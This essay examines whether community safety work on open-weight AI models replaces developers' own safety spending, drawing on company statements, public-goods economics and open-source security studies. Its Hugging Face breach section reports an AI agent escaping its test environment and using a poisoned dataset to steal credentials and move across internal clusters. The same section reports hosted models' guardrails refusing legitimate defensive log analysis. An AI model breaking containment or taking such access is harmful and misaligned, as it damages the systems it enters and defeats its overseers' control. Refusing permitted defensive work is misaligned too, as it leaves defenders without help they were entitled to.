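# Does the open-source community replace open-weight AI developers' own safety investment?

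## The claim that openness spreads safety work, and how to test it

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and change. Meta, the French company Mistral AI and a number of Chinese developers publish such models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly sell access to models that stay on computers under their control. Companies that favor publication argue that it makes a model safer because many outsiders can test it, audit it and build protections for it. Developers also do their own safety work, which takes staff, computing power and time. If outsiders do some of that work for free, a developer might do less of it, or might do more because outside help makes its own work more valuable.

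### Weights, safeguards and red-teaming

A language model computes each piece of its answer by combining the user's text with a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets their values. *Beyond the binary*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behavior. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion at a time. Two Apple desktop computers can hold the entire model, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

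A closed model is one that people can use only through a service its developer controls. At OpenAI and Anthropic, users submit a prompt, often through an application programming interface (API), and receive an answer (Fortune, 2025). Because the prompts pass through the developer's computers, closed developers can monitor use and bar bad actors, as TIME noted in 2024. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer doesn't send the developer any data.

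Companies often call open-weight models "open source." In software, the term means that anyone can read and change a program's instructions. Weights have no comparable readable form, so people learn about them mostly by running the model and seeing what it does. A developer may also publish the weights but keep the training data private, as Mistral did with its Mistral 3 models in December 2025. Outsiders then cannot check what the model was trained on, though anyone with the weights can still measure how it behaves. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, objected that true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible without documented data, which is too strong a claim about performance.

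Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, and if it shares the result, that new model is a derivative of the original. Developers also fine-tune models for safety by training them on harmful requests paired with refusals.

Those trained refusals are one kind of safeguard, a term for anything intended to stop a model from helping with harm. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, or run a separate filter that checks what users type and what the model writes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models for this filtering. Whoever deploys one writes a policy, and the model classifies messages against it.

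Once the weights are public, it matters whether a safeguard is part of them. Refusals and the effects of data filtering are in the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets them and can try to train them away. A filter between the model and its users is a separate program. The developer of a closed model can apply one to every user, but people who download weights decide for themselves whether to run one.

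Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Outsiders can red-team a closed model by writing prompts. If a model's weights are open, they can also fine-tune it or examine its internal calculations while it produces an answer.

### What the companies have claimed

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the argument in July 2024, in an essay he published alongside a new generation of the company's Llama models. On unintentional harm, he argued that open systems are safer because their transparency lets more people scrutinize and improve them. "Historically, open-source software has been more secure for this reason," he wrote, in a passage that TIME quoted. On deliberate misuse, he said that governments and large companies have more computing power than criminals and can use their own AI to police them. That second argument doesn't rely on people testing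 Llama for flaws, so his claim about scrutiny was always narrower than the general claim that open models are safer.

Then, in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source," which Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read as a possible retreat from open release. By August 10, 2026, he was promising to resume it. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of that date, he argued that widely used open-source software has the better security record, since "more people can identify vulnerabilities, harden the systems, and easily upgrade." That sentence, from a passage on cybersecurity, is about open-source systems in general, but he applied the lesson to AI models in the lines that followed. When Muse Spark Open came out two months later, Meta described open releases as "part of how safety work advances across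 the field."

Much of the August essay rests on another idea, that superintelligence is safest when many people have it and can check one another. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, criticized Zuckerberg for recasting safety as a matter of who holds power. The column argued that the pressing problem is whether anyone can control the systems. That dispute is separate from the claim about outside testing, because power could be widely spread among people who never test anything, and a closed model can have many outside testers.

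Mistral AI made its version of the claim in September 2023, on the day it released its first model. *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) said open models would let public institutions and private companies "audit generative systems for flaws" and detect bad uses of them. It also called community-backed development the surest way to fight censorship and bias. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, went further in 2024, telling TIME that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models: "I only see benefits."

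Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing models and is one of the strongest advocates of community safety work, has put more weight on institutions. Its *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) welcomed OpenAI's open filter models because "safety cannot scale if it remains proprietary." The post argued that when a handful of actors write the rules, everyone inherits their blind spots, and users cannot see or repair the failures. It also noted that OpenAI had kept private the policies and examples behind its own safety systems. A good part of the community work it called for was still unbuilt in late 2025, including safety benchmarks that researchers and communities develop together, public registries of safeguards, and testing open to non-experts as well as experts.

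Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face have since argued the point jointly in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter of July 24, 2026 that urged the US government not to restrict open models. NVIDIA's copy lists all three as signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August and quoted the letter's line that relying solely on closed models "is not inherently safe." Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed within days, though both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic had not signed.

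The fullest statement came from another signatory, the Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source software projects. Its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says that when models are open, many people outside the developer can study how they behave, find their weaknesses, build protections for them and keep making them better. It adds that openness alone does not guarantee trust and that AI still requires rigorous testing and strong safeguards.

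None of these statements promises or implies that developers will spend less. Meta's imply the opposite. According to Meta, it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and tested the model against its internal framework before release. In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that labs should keep working to reduce biological and chemical risks in their models, and that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases. Mistral has come closer to handing safety work to others. 404 Media reported that in 2023 Mistral described an early model as having no moderation mechanism and said it looked forward to working on guardrails with the community. The documentation for its later Medium 3.5 model, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas, assigns deployers "primary responsibility for use-case-specific safety controls." That clause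 concerns controls for particular uses and doesn't indicate how much Mistral spends on the safety of the model itself.

### The Hugging Face breach

Zuckerberg gave a recent example in his August essay when he wrote that companies handling security incidents, "like HuggingFace," had relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities." The Linux Foundation cited the same case, as did NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which announced a coalition that includes Mistral and Hugging Face.

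Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems in July 2026 through a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. The agent then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know at the time which model was behind the attack. Platformer later attributed the attack to an internal OpenAI agent that should have stayed in an isolated test environment.

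Hugging Face's staff needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. No attacker data or stolen credentials left the company's systems.

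This episode is good evidence that open models are useful to defenders, but it has little bearing on whether outsiders make open models safer. The weaknesses Hugging Face fixed were in its own data-processing software, and the company credits GLM-5.2 with analyzing the log, not with writing the repairs. Nobody tested GLM-5.2 for dangerous behavior or improved its safeguards, and the model did not change. Part of its value was that staff could use it without an outside provider's guardrails. Hugging Face cautioned that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

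### Three tests

The claim that openness spreads safety work is easier to check in three parts, each of which requires its own evidence.

The activity test measures whether outsiders do safety work, meaning testing, auditing, research and tool-building by people the developer does not employ, whether or not they are paid. An NVIDIA engineer who builds a tool for testing Mistral's models counts, and so does an academic who studies them on a government grant. Permission to inspect a model doesn't show that anyone has inspected it, so the test requires counting inspections and recording who did them, which models they covered, how thorough they were, and who paid.

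**Does the work reach the models people run?** Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a model to give dangerous instructions. The developer of a closed model can retrain it or adjust a filter, and every user gets the change at once. With an open-weight model, somebody has to produce a corrected version, then everyone who runs the old one has to replace it. Meta listed seven companies offering Muse Spark Open through APIs on the day of release and four sites for downloading the weights, and each host and downloader decides separately whether to switch. Owners of derivatives would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new version. Zuckerberg's sentence about open-source security includes this step ("easily upgrade"), which is the one most open to doubt when the software is a model. The Centre for Future Generations accepts that community review generally makes open-source software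 more secure, but objects that users of open-weight models can remove the guardrails with minimal effort and that nobody can recall a release.

Outside safety work **replaces** a developer's own investment if the developer invests less than it would have had no outside work existed. Suppose a developer would employ twenty people on safety if nobody else looked at its models, and outsiders contribute the equivalent of ten more. If the developer keeps its twenty, the total is thirty. If it cuts its team to fifteen, the outside work has crowded out five of its staff and the total is twenty-five. If it cuts to eight, the total is eighteen, which is less than the model would have had with no outside help. Outside work is a substitute for inside investment if it leads the developer to cut back, and a complement if it makes inside investment worth more and so leads the developer to increase it.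 Economists have formal models of when to expect each.

Outsiders can do a lot of safety work, and that work can reach users, without replacing the developer's own. One reason is that reports of flaws create work for the developer. Its staff have to reproduce the problem, decide how serious it is, train a corrected version and check that the correction has not broken something else. A company that receives more reports may need a larger team to act on them.

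Publication also makes a mistake more serious, since the developer cannot take the weights back. Meta did extra safety training on Muse Spark Open because it was going to publish the model, though its announcement gives no figure for how much. Scrutiny by users can also give a developer a reason to invest in safety. Meta argued in an August 2026 essay that people will not adopt AI agents they do not trust, so a company that wants billions of users has to make agents serve those users' interests.

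The reverse is also possible, and worse. A developer might cut its safety team because it expects outsiders to fill the gap, but the outsiders might never come, or might work on a more popular model. Replacement would then have occurred even though the activity test had failed.

A small safety budget at an open-weight company does not prove that outside work has replaced the company's own. Mistral has less money and computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic, as WIRED pointed out in 2026, and might spend less on safety even if it kept its weights private. A cut in safety spending would be good evidence of replacement if it followed growth in outside safety work and that growth explained it better than a shortage of money did. A record of managers giving outside work as their reason for the cut would also count as evidence.

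### Which tasks outsiders can take on

Outside safety work can replace a developer's own only on tasks that outsiders can do. Developers have a wide range of duties. A safety framework for frontier models on the website of METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has separate headings for evaluation teams, monitoring after release and readiness for serious incidents, and it lists independent external evaluators under the monitoring heading. The table lists six common tasks and what an outsider would need for each.

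| Task | Can outsiders do it? | Stage | Access they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Not for another developer's model, unless it brings them in; they can filter data for models they train themselves | Before or during training | The training data and a say in the training run |
| Safety training | Yes, on their own copy, which makes it a derivative | After release | Weights, training examples and computing power |
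| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Only if the developer invites them | After training, before publication | Early access to the model, preferably including a version with its refusals switched off |
| Red-teaming | Yes | Any time after release; earlier by invitation | Prompts alone for many attacks; weights for fine-tuning attacks and study of the model's internals |
| Monitoring use | Hosting companies can watch their own customers; nobody can watch private copies | After release | Records of prompts and answers |
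| Responding to incidents | In part: hosts can cut off a user, victims can repair their own systems, and anyone can publish a corrected derivative | During and after an incident | Control of the service or system involved; weights for a corrected model |

Public weights help outsiders most with safety training and red-teaming. An outsider working with a closed model can write prompts and, if the developer sells fine-tuning, do some on the developer's terms. With the weights, they can retrain the model however they like and publish the result. Safety training and red-teaming are therefore the tasks where a developer could most plausibly leave some of the work to others.

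Data filtering is at the other extreme. It happens before there are finished weights to publish, and outsiders often cannot check how well the developer did it. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades developers on disclosure, gave Mistral zero for information on how it acquires data and quoted the company's explanation: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

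Outsiders can test a model before release only if the developer gives them access, which it can do whether or not it plans to publish the weights. Zuckerberg proposed in August 2026 that leading labs give the government models that are still in training, along with technical staff, so that officials could find and repair weak points in critical systems early. A closed developer could do the same, so publishing the weights later adds nothing to testing at this stage.

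Mistral's 2023 statement suggested that open models would help institutions detect bad uses of AI, giving misinformation as its example. The word "detect" can mislead here, because it refers to recognizing harmful material after it has appeared in public. A closed developer's monitoring can catch a user partway through a series of suspicious requests and end the account. Companies that host an open-weight model can do the same for their own customers, but a person running Muse Spark Open on two desktop computers has no provider to monitor them.

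The same limit applies when something goes wrong. A host can withdraw a model from its service, and the developer can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but neither can withdraw the copies people already have. The Linux Foundation concedes in its case for open weights that released weights are "beyond any single developer's control" and that modified versions can be hard to trace. Outsiders who respond to an incident can likewise only offer a safer copy.

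## What economic theory predicts about free outside labor

When outsiders offer free safety work, a developer may cut its own. Whether it does depends on what it gains from a safer model and on how the two kinds of work combine. Economists have studied the same choice among charity donors, military allies and open-source programmers, and their results help show which facts about AI developers would answer the question.

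### Why one gift can reduce another

A public good is something many people can use at once and nobody can easily keep others from using. The safety of an open-weight model is partly a public good. If a researcher trains a dangerous behavior out of a model and publishes the corrected weights, everyone who runs them benefits, including people who did none of the work.

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard theory of such goods. In its model, each person divides their income between private spending and gifts to the public good. People take one another's gifts as given and care about the total, whoever supplied it. Under very weak assumptions, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which nobody wants to change their own gift.

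If a donor plans to give a library $300 and then hears that someone else has given it $100, she can give up to $100 less and the library will still get at least the $300 she had planned. Her gift falls, which economists call crowding out.

The theory predicts, surprisingly, that if a government taxes every donor $100 and gives the money to the library, each donor will give exactly $100 less and the library will gain nothing. Andreoni and Kanbur, in *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (2007), listed this among the findings that had occupied economists for two decades. The offset is exact only if the money comes from people who were already giving and all of them keep giving afterward. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) reviewed these conditions in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*.

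Outside safety work rarely meets those conditions. When a university group tests a Llama model on a government grant, the money doesn't come out of Meta's budget, so Meta has in effect received a gift. In the theory, a donor who receives a gift puts some of it toward the public good and some toward other things, so Meta would cut its own safety spending, but by less than the outside work was worth.

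A large company may not behave like a household. It can fund any project that returns more than it costs, so being somewhat richer doesn't change how much safety it wants to buy. It would then, once again, cut its own safety work by as much as outsiders contribute. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the theory to computer security on this basis, treating income as less important than costs, benefits and the chance of failure. A startup that is short of cash would behave more like a household.

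### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration and describe no actual company. A developer spends s on safety, and outsiders do work worth c, in the same units. The developer's gain from safety is 10·ln(s + c), where ln is the natural logarithm, a function that keeps rising but ever more slowly. It chooses s to make the following as large as possible:

10·ln(s + c) − s

If the developer spends s on safety and outsiders contribute c, one more unit of the developer's spending brings in 10/(s + c) and costs 1. The developer therefore keeps spending until s + c equals 10. It spends 10 with no outside work, but only 7 if outsiders contribute 3, so the total stays at 10. The outside work saves the developer 3 units and makes the AI model no safer.

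Outside work often fits a developer's needs imperfectly, because testers report the same flaw twice or study a version the developer has already replaced. If the 3 units are worth half as much to the developer as its own work, they count as 1.5 units and the developer spends 8.5 units.

Now suppose that 40% of the model's use is on copies without safeguards. Experiments have measured how easily people can make such copies. If the developer gains nothing from safety work on those copies, the 10 in its formula becomes 6. With 3 units of full-value outside work, it spends 3, and the total falls to 6. The developer's spending has fallen by 7 units, from 10 to 3, but it would have cut 4 of those units even without outside work. Only the other 3 are crowding out, so attributing the whole cut to the community would give a figure more than double the community's actual effect.

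The effect reverses if outside work makes inside work more valuable. Let c stand for outside reports of flaws and s for spending on the staff who repair them, and suppose the developer chooses s to maximize 4·√(s·c) − s. One more unit of spending brings in 2·√(c/s), which equals its cost when s = 4c. The developer therefore spends 4 with 1 unit of outside work and 12 with 3 units. The formula shows only the direction of the effect, since the developer would unrealistically spend nothing when c is zero.

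In the first formula, the value of the developer's next dollar is 10/(s + c), which shrinks as outside work, c, grows, so outside work is a substitute. In the second, that value is 2·√(c/s), which increases with c, so outside work is a complement.

### Why crowding out is usually partial

Andreoni (1993) designed the experiment in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* to favor complete crowding out. Economics undergraduates played in groups of three, and each had seven tokens to keep or put into a group investment that paid all three players. The equilibrium contribution was three tokens each, though all three players would have earned more if each had put in six. In another version, a tax took two tokens from each player and invested them for the group. The equilibrium was still three tokens each, including the two taken by the tax, so the predicted voluntary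 contribution fell to one.

Complete crowding out would have produced the same average contribution in both versions. With the tax included, the taxed players contributed 0.57 tokens more than the others. The two-token tax therefore displaced about 1.43 tokens of voluntary giving, or 71.5% of the tax. The figure was 84% in the last round before the groups were reshuffled, when players had the least reason to think about their partners' future choices.

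Estimates from real donations were much lower. Andreoni cited studies that found government grants displacing private giving at rates of about 28% and 5%, and a study of public radio that found a rate of roughly 13%. He explained that crowding out was incomplete because people get something from the act of giving itself. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), he had named social pressure, guilt, sympathy and a "warm glow" as possible motives. Someone else's gift doesn't satisfy these motives, so it can't fully replace one's own.

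Companies can get credit for their own safety work, even though they don't feel a warm glow as donors do. A bank choosing a model, for example, may want to see the developer's own test results. Doing the work in-house also teaches staff things they can use on the next model. Suppose, in the worked example, that 2 of the 10 comes from these benefits, so that the developer maximizes 8·ln(s + c) + 2·ln(s) − s. It still spends 10 with no outside work. With 3 units of outside work, it spends about 7.8 instead of the 7 it would spend without these benefits, and the total rises to about 10.8. The reason for expecting partial crowding out therefore applies to AI developers too, but the measured percentages don't, since they come from students and charity donors.

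Varian shows that if everyone cares only about the result, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and everyone else free-rides. For a model's safety, that party would often be the developer, and the community would contribute nothing. Outsiders contribute because they have other reasons to, such as publications, wages, prizes or conviction. Those reasons also influence what they work on. For example, a new kind of attack makes a better academic paper than another check that an old one no longer works.

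### Total, weakest and best effort

How much additional contributors improve a system's security depends on how their efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three possibilities, which Varian explains with a city's walls. If the wall's strength depends on everyone's combined work, the city's safety depends on total effort. If attackers will come over at the lowest point, it depends on the weakest effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best effort.

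The worked example's first formula is a case of total effort. Varian found that when contributors are identical, total effort stays the same however many people join, because each does less. Adding people therefore helps less than the usual argument for openness suggests, and it can even do harm. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) showed that a system can become less reliable when more people back one another up, because each leaves the work to the rest. The usual real-world example is Heartbleed, a serious flaw that sat for two years in a widely used open-source encryption program.

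But some contributors find the work easier than others. In Varian's model, a total-effort system becomes more reliable as such a mix of people joins, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work very easy. This is the best theoretical case for publishing weights. A developer may employ excellent testers and still have nobody who speaks a particular language or knows a particular branch of chemistry. Publishing the weights lets people with that knowledge examine the model, and finding one of them may be worth more than adding another thousand casual users.

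When the weakest effort determines the outcome, each party matches the other up to the most it would ever want to do. If the developer is willing to go as high as 10 but its partner stops at 3, the developer also stops at 3, since anything more would be wasted. If the partner raises its effort to 5, so does the developer. Outside effort then complements the developer's own. Adding people makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who does very little.

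In Varian's analysis, one party does all the work under best effort, just as under total effort. *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989) reported that laboratory players' behavior strongly confirmed the basic theory's predictions for all three cases when they moved in turn, but less fully when they chose at the same time.

The table matches safety tasks to the closest case. The right-hand column assumes that outsiders' work is good enough for the developer to use.

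| Safety task | Closest case | Likely effect of more outside work on the developer's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for flaws after release | Total effort, if testers look in different places | Down |
| Building a content filter, benchmark or testing tool | Best effort, since everyone can copy the best one | Down, possibly to zero |
| Repairing the flaws that testers report | Complement, since a report needs staff to act on it | Up |
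| Stopping a determined misuser who can choose among hosts and copies | Weakest effort | Up if the laxest host improves; none if copies without safeguards remain easy to get |
| Filtering training data or testing before release | None, unless the developer invites outsiders in | No direct effect |

The row on determined misusers needs the most care, because ordinary customers behave differently. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the least protected copy, so a strict host adds little if a lax one is easy to find. An ordinary customer doesn't look for an unsafe copy, so a host that installs a corrected model protects that customer whatever other hosts do. Many real problems are mixed in this way. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, studied "weaker-link" goods, where the lowest effort counts most but higher ones still help, and "better-shot" goods, where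 the highest effort counts most but others still add something. Their examples included the control of computer viruses and of disease.

### The developer moves first

In the worked example, outsiders contribute 3 whatever the developer does. They might instead look at the finished model and contribute more if it seems unsafe. A developer that expects this has a reason to invest less in safety.

Suppose the developer's formula is unchanged, and outsiders will add whatever it takes to bring total safety work up to 6. If the developer spends 10, outsiders add nothing and its net gain is 10·ln(10) − 10, or about 13. If it spends nothing, outsiders supply all 6 and its net gain is 10·ln(6), or about 17.9. The developer does better by spending nothing, though total safety work falls from 10 to 6. If the outsiders' target were below about 3.7, the developer would do better by supplying the whole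 10 itself.

Varian proved the general version. When total effort decides and the parties move in turn, the result is never safer than when they move together, and it can be less safe. Security is highest if the party with less to gain relative to its costs goes first. Open release often puts the parties in the opposite order, because the developer usually has more at stake than any volunteer and always makes the first move. (When the weakest effort decides, taking turns does no harm, and it helps the parties settle on the highest level they can both accept.)

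Two features of AI development weaken a developer's temptation to rely on free outside safety work. First, outsiders cannot make up for everything a developer leaves undone. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) notes that developers make critical safety decisions while selecting data and during the main training, which means that much of the design is fixed before outsiders see the weights. Second, developers release new models regularly, and outsiders who had to fix the safety problems in one release may decline to do so for the next.

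Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyzed a similar sequence in which a developer sets a model's initial safety, another company fine-tunes the model, and the two share the revenue. They assumed that revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety and that each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. Under those assumptions, the fine-tuner adds the same amount of safety however much the developer added. The developer therefore gains nothing by holding back, and neither company's safety investment crowds out the other's.

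That changes when a regulator sets a minimum for the fine-tuner alone. In their simplest case, every cost and revenue parameter equals 1. If the two companies split the revenue evenly and there is no rule, each adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.50. With a required minimum of 0.49, the developer's best choice is to add nothing and the fine-tuner supplies the entire 0.49, so the product ends up slightly less safe than with no rule.

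The developer in that example can cut back because someone else is obliged to make up the difference, but volunteers have no such obligation. A company that trims its safety team in the hope of free help therefore takes a bigger risk than one whose customers must meet a legal standard.

### Liability, fees and reputation

Liability can make the developer care about harm to other people. Varian shows that when safety depends on total effort, the party that can prevent failures at the lowest cost has the right incentive if it must pay for others' losses. Suppose the public values safety as much as the developer does, and the law makes the developer bear the public's losses too. The 10 in its formula becomes 20, so with 3 units of outside work it spends 17 instead of 7. Liability raises the developer's spending but doesn't reduce crowding out, because the developer would have spent 20 without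 the outside work, which still displaces 3 units.

A negligence rule can do both. A court sets a level of due care, and the developer pays only if its own care fell short. Outside work doesn't count toward that level. If due care meant 9 units of the developer's own work, and the penalty for doing less were large enough, the developer would do all 9 even with 3 units of outside help, for a total of 12. Varian found that negligence rules are also needed when the weakest effort determines the outcome, because strict liability, which makes a party pay however careful it was, does not in general produce the right effort there. Legal duties that developers cannot meet with other people's work would have a similar effect.

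The effect of reputation depends on how customers assign blame. If they blame the developer for any failure, it has a larger stake in the model's total safety, as it would under strict liability. If they ask what the developer itself did to prevent the failure, its own work has a value that outside work can't replace. Outside testing can also strengthen the effect of reputation, because published comparisons let customers see which models are safer and reward the companies that invested.

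Releasing a model's weights may make safety more important to the developer, because it cannot recall them. If release raises the total safety work the developer wants from 10 units to 14, and outsiders provide 3, the developer provides 11 itself. That is more than the 10 it would provide for a closed model with no outside help. Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open is consistent with this.

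Open release can also weaken an incentive that closed developers have to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to its model to several competing firms. Only the firms lose money from accidents, but the provider still invests in safety because firms will pay more for access to a safer model. As the provider's investment rises, the firms cut theirs, but the combined level never falls. The provider may still invest too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value it creates.

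Tsoy left open-weight models to future work. The obvious difference is that people who download weights pay no access fee. If we set the provider's bargaining power to zero in Tsoy's formulas, so that the provider earns nothing above its running costs, its extra safety investment also falls to zero. This result is too pessimistic for real companies, which may sell hosted versions of their open models or use them to attract customers to other products. But it suggests that a developer's income from a model could matter more to its safety budget than how much volunteer help it gets. Tsoy's analysis covers only everyday errors, such as toxic replies or bad advice, not catastrophic risks.

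### The size and sign of the effect

Laufer and colleagues find that a minimum standard for the downstream firms can backfire by reducing investment, but in Tsoy's model such a standard never reduces anyone's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler cost function and its treatment of competition and bargaining. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, and theory alone cannot show which is closer to the AI industry.

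The size of any crowding out is just as uncertain. Estimates for giving range from 5% in one study of donations to 84% in the final rounds of a laboratory game, and none concerns a company deciding how many safety researchers to employ.

When a developer has several safety tasks, it is unclear even whether free outside work raises or lowers its total safety spending. Suppose its budget for finding flaws follows the first formula in the worked example and its budget for repairs follows the second. Each unit of outside work on finding flaws then cuts the developer's spending by 1, while each unit of outside work on preparing reports for its repair staff raises it by 4. Total spending falls only if more than 80% of the outside work goes into finding flaws. If the 4 in the second formula were a 2, that threshold would be 50%.

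The same piece of outside work can replace some of a developer's safety work and create a need for more. An outsider who finds a way around a model's refusals saves the developer from searching for it, but also gives the developer a flaw to fix. A company could respond by shrinking its red team and hiring more people to retrain models, without changing its total safety budget. Detecting that shift would require spending figures broken down by task.

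## What open-source software shows about volunteer security work

Meta points to the security record of open-source software when it argues that open AI models will be safer. That record covers nearly thirty years and includes surveys, studies of flaws and some famous failures. It can show how much security work outsiders did, who paid for it, and how companies used their own money in the meantime.

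### The "enough eyeballs" argument

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the argument its best-known form in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He had watched several thousand part-time developers build the Linux operating system over the internet, and he named the idea Linus's Law after Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds. More fully, the law holds that if enough people test and develop a program, someone will soon diagnose almost any problem and someone will find the fix obvious.

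Raymond reasoned that people use a program in different ways and know different things, so a bug that baffles one person may be easy for another. Bug hunters also don't have to coordinate much, so a project can keep adding them. Torvalds corrected him on one point, saying that the person who finds a problem often isn't the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the harder part.

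Raymond also described the conditions that made this work for Linux. Users had the source code (the program's instructions in readable form), and many of them were programmers. In the early 1990s Torvalds sometimes released a new version more than once a day, so fixes reached users before many of them had wasted time on the same bug. People also worked on problems that bothered them, and the essay's first lesson is that good software starts with "a developer's personal itch."

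Most bugs that bother people show up in ordinary use. Raymond began his project because his mail program got reply addresses wrong. But a security flaw can exist in a program that works perfectly for every honest user, so someone has to look for it deliberately.

*Increased security through open source* (2008) applied the argument to security, pointing out that anyone can inspect open code or hire a reviewer of their choice, and that users can repair flaws without waiting for the supplier. The paper also cited evidence that open-source projects release patches almost twice as fast as closed ones. But fast patches help only after somebody has found the flaw, so the argument still depends on how many people examine the code.

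### How much time people give to security

In a survey that the Linux Foundation (2020) ran with Harvard researchers, contributors to open-source software reported spending an average of 2.27% of their contribution time on security, or about 14 minutes for someone who contributes ten hours a week. The share they wanted to spend was only 0.06% higher, according to the survey report as quoted in *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation* (Cloutier, 2021).

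The exact figure of 2.27% is uncertain. Nearly 1,200 contributors answered some of the survey's questions, but just over 600 finished it, according to AIwire's *Open Source Survey Reviews Project Security and Sustainability Issues* (2020). Cloutier couldn't reproduce the figure from the survey data and found no explanation of the calculation in the report. The report also describes it as time spent "responding to security issues," which would leave out time spent preventing flaws by writing careful code.

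The reluctance is easier to believe because experienced developers describe it too. In *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, a message to a security mailing list, Allbery (2026) compared urgent security work to writing tests and documentation. He wrote that most developers enjoy it less than other parts of the job and do it more from obligation than for fun.

Many of these contributors were paid for their work. About 52% said they were paid specifically to develop open-source software, and about 49% said their employer paid them to contribute. The "community" work that a company benefits from is therefore often work that another company paid for.

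Unpaid work is more common among maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers to meet security standards, surveyed more than 400 of them in mid-2024. It reported the main result in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. According to *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*, 44% of respondents were unpaid and would have liked to be paid, while another 16% were unpaid and didn't want payment. Maintenance was an explicit part of a salaried job for 24%.

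Maintainers tend to spend more time on projects that provide more of their income. In an earlier survey, described in Tidelift's *The more maintainers get paid, the more they work on open source*, 81% of maintainers who earned most or all of their income from their projects spent more than 20 hours a week on them, compared with 27% of those who earned some of their income that way. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reported that, in the 2024 survey, paid maintainers were also 55% more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices.

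That doesn't prove that pay made the difference, because a widely used project attracts both money and demands for better security. Tidelift also has a commercial interest in the result, and 19% of the maintainers it surveyed received income from the company. For those maintainers, though, pay plausibly did make a difference, since they follow the practices Tidelift pays them to follow.

### Do more developers mean fewer flaws?

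Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, tested Linus's Law on Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They used the project's records to compare who had changed each file with the file's known security flaws. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability than the others, according to a summary in *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022).

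Meneely's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives the underlying percentages from a later version of the data. Of the kernel files with nine or more developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest. Meneely found the same pattern in the programming language PHP and in Wireshark, a network traffic analyzer.

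The result is weaker evidence against Raymond than it looks. Meneely counted people who changed a file, while the eyeballs argument is mostly about people who read and test the code. Vulnerable kernel files had gone through an average of 14.2 rounds of changes, compared with 4.0 for other files. Every change can introduce a flaw, so the busiest files would probably have had more flaws even if one person had made all the changes. The data also include only flaws that somebody had found, and people may search busy files harder. Finally, only 9.5% of the vulnerable files had nine or more developers.

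Another of Meneely's measures partly supports Raymond. He linked developers in a network if they had changed the same file within a month of each other. Files that connected otherwise separate groups of developers were more likely to be vulnerable. Meneely took this to mean that such groups should work together more, which would give each file a wider range of viewpoints.

A newer study is closer to Raymond's view. *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric* (2020) measured the share of a project's code changes that fix bugs. A high share normally suggests poor code, but in very popular projects the paper interpreted it as a sign that a large community finds bugs efficiently. The share alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and it covers bugs of every kind. The paper's two examples, TensorFlow and React, also come from Google and Facebook, which pay staff to work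 on them.

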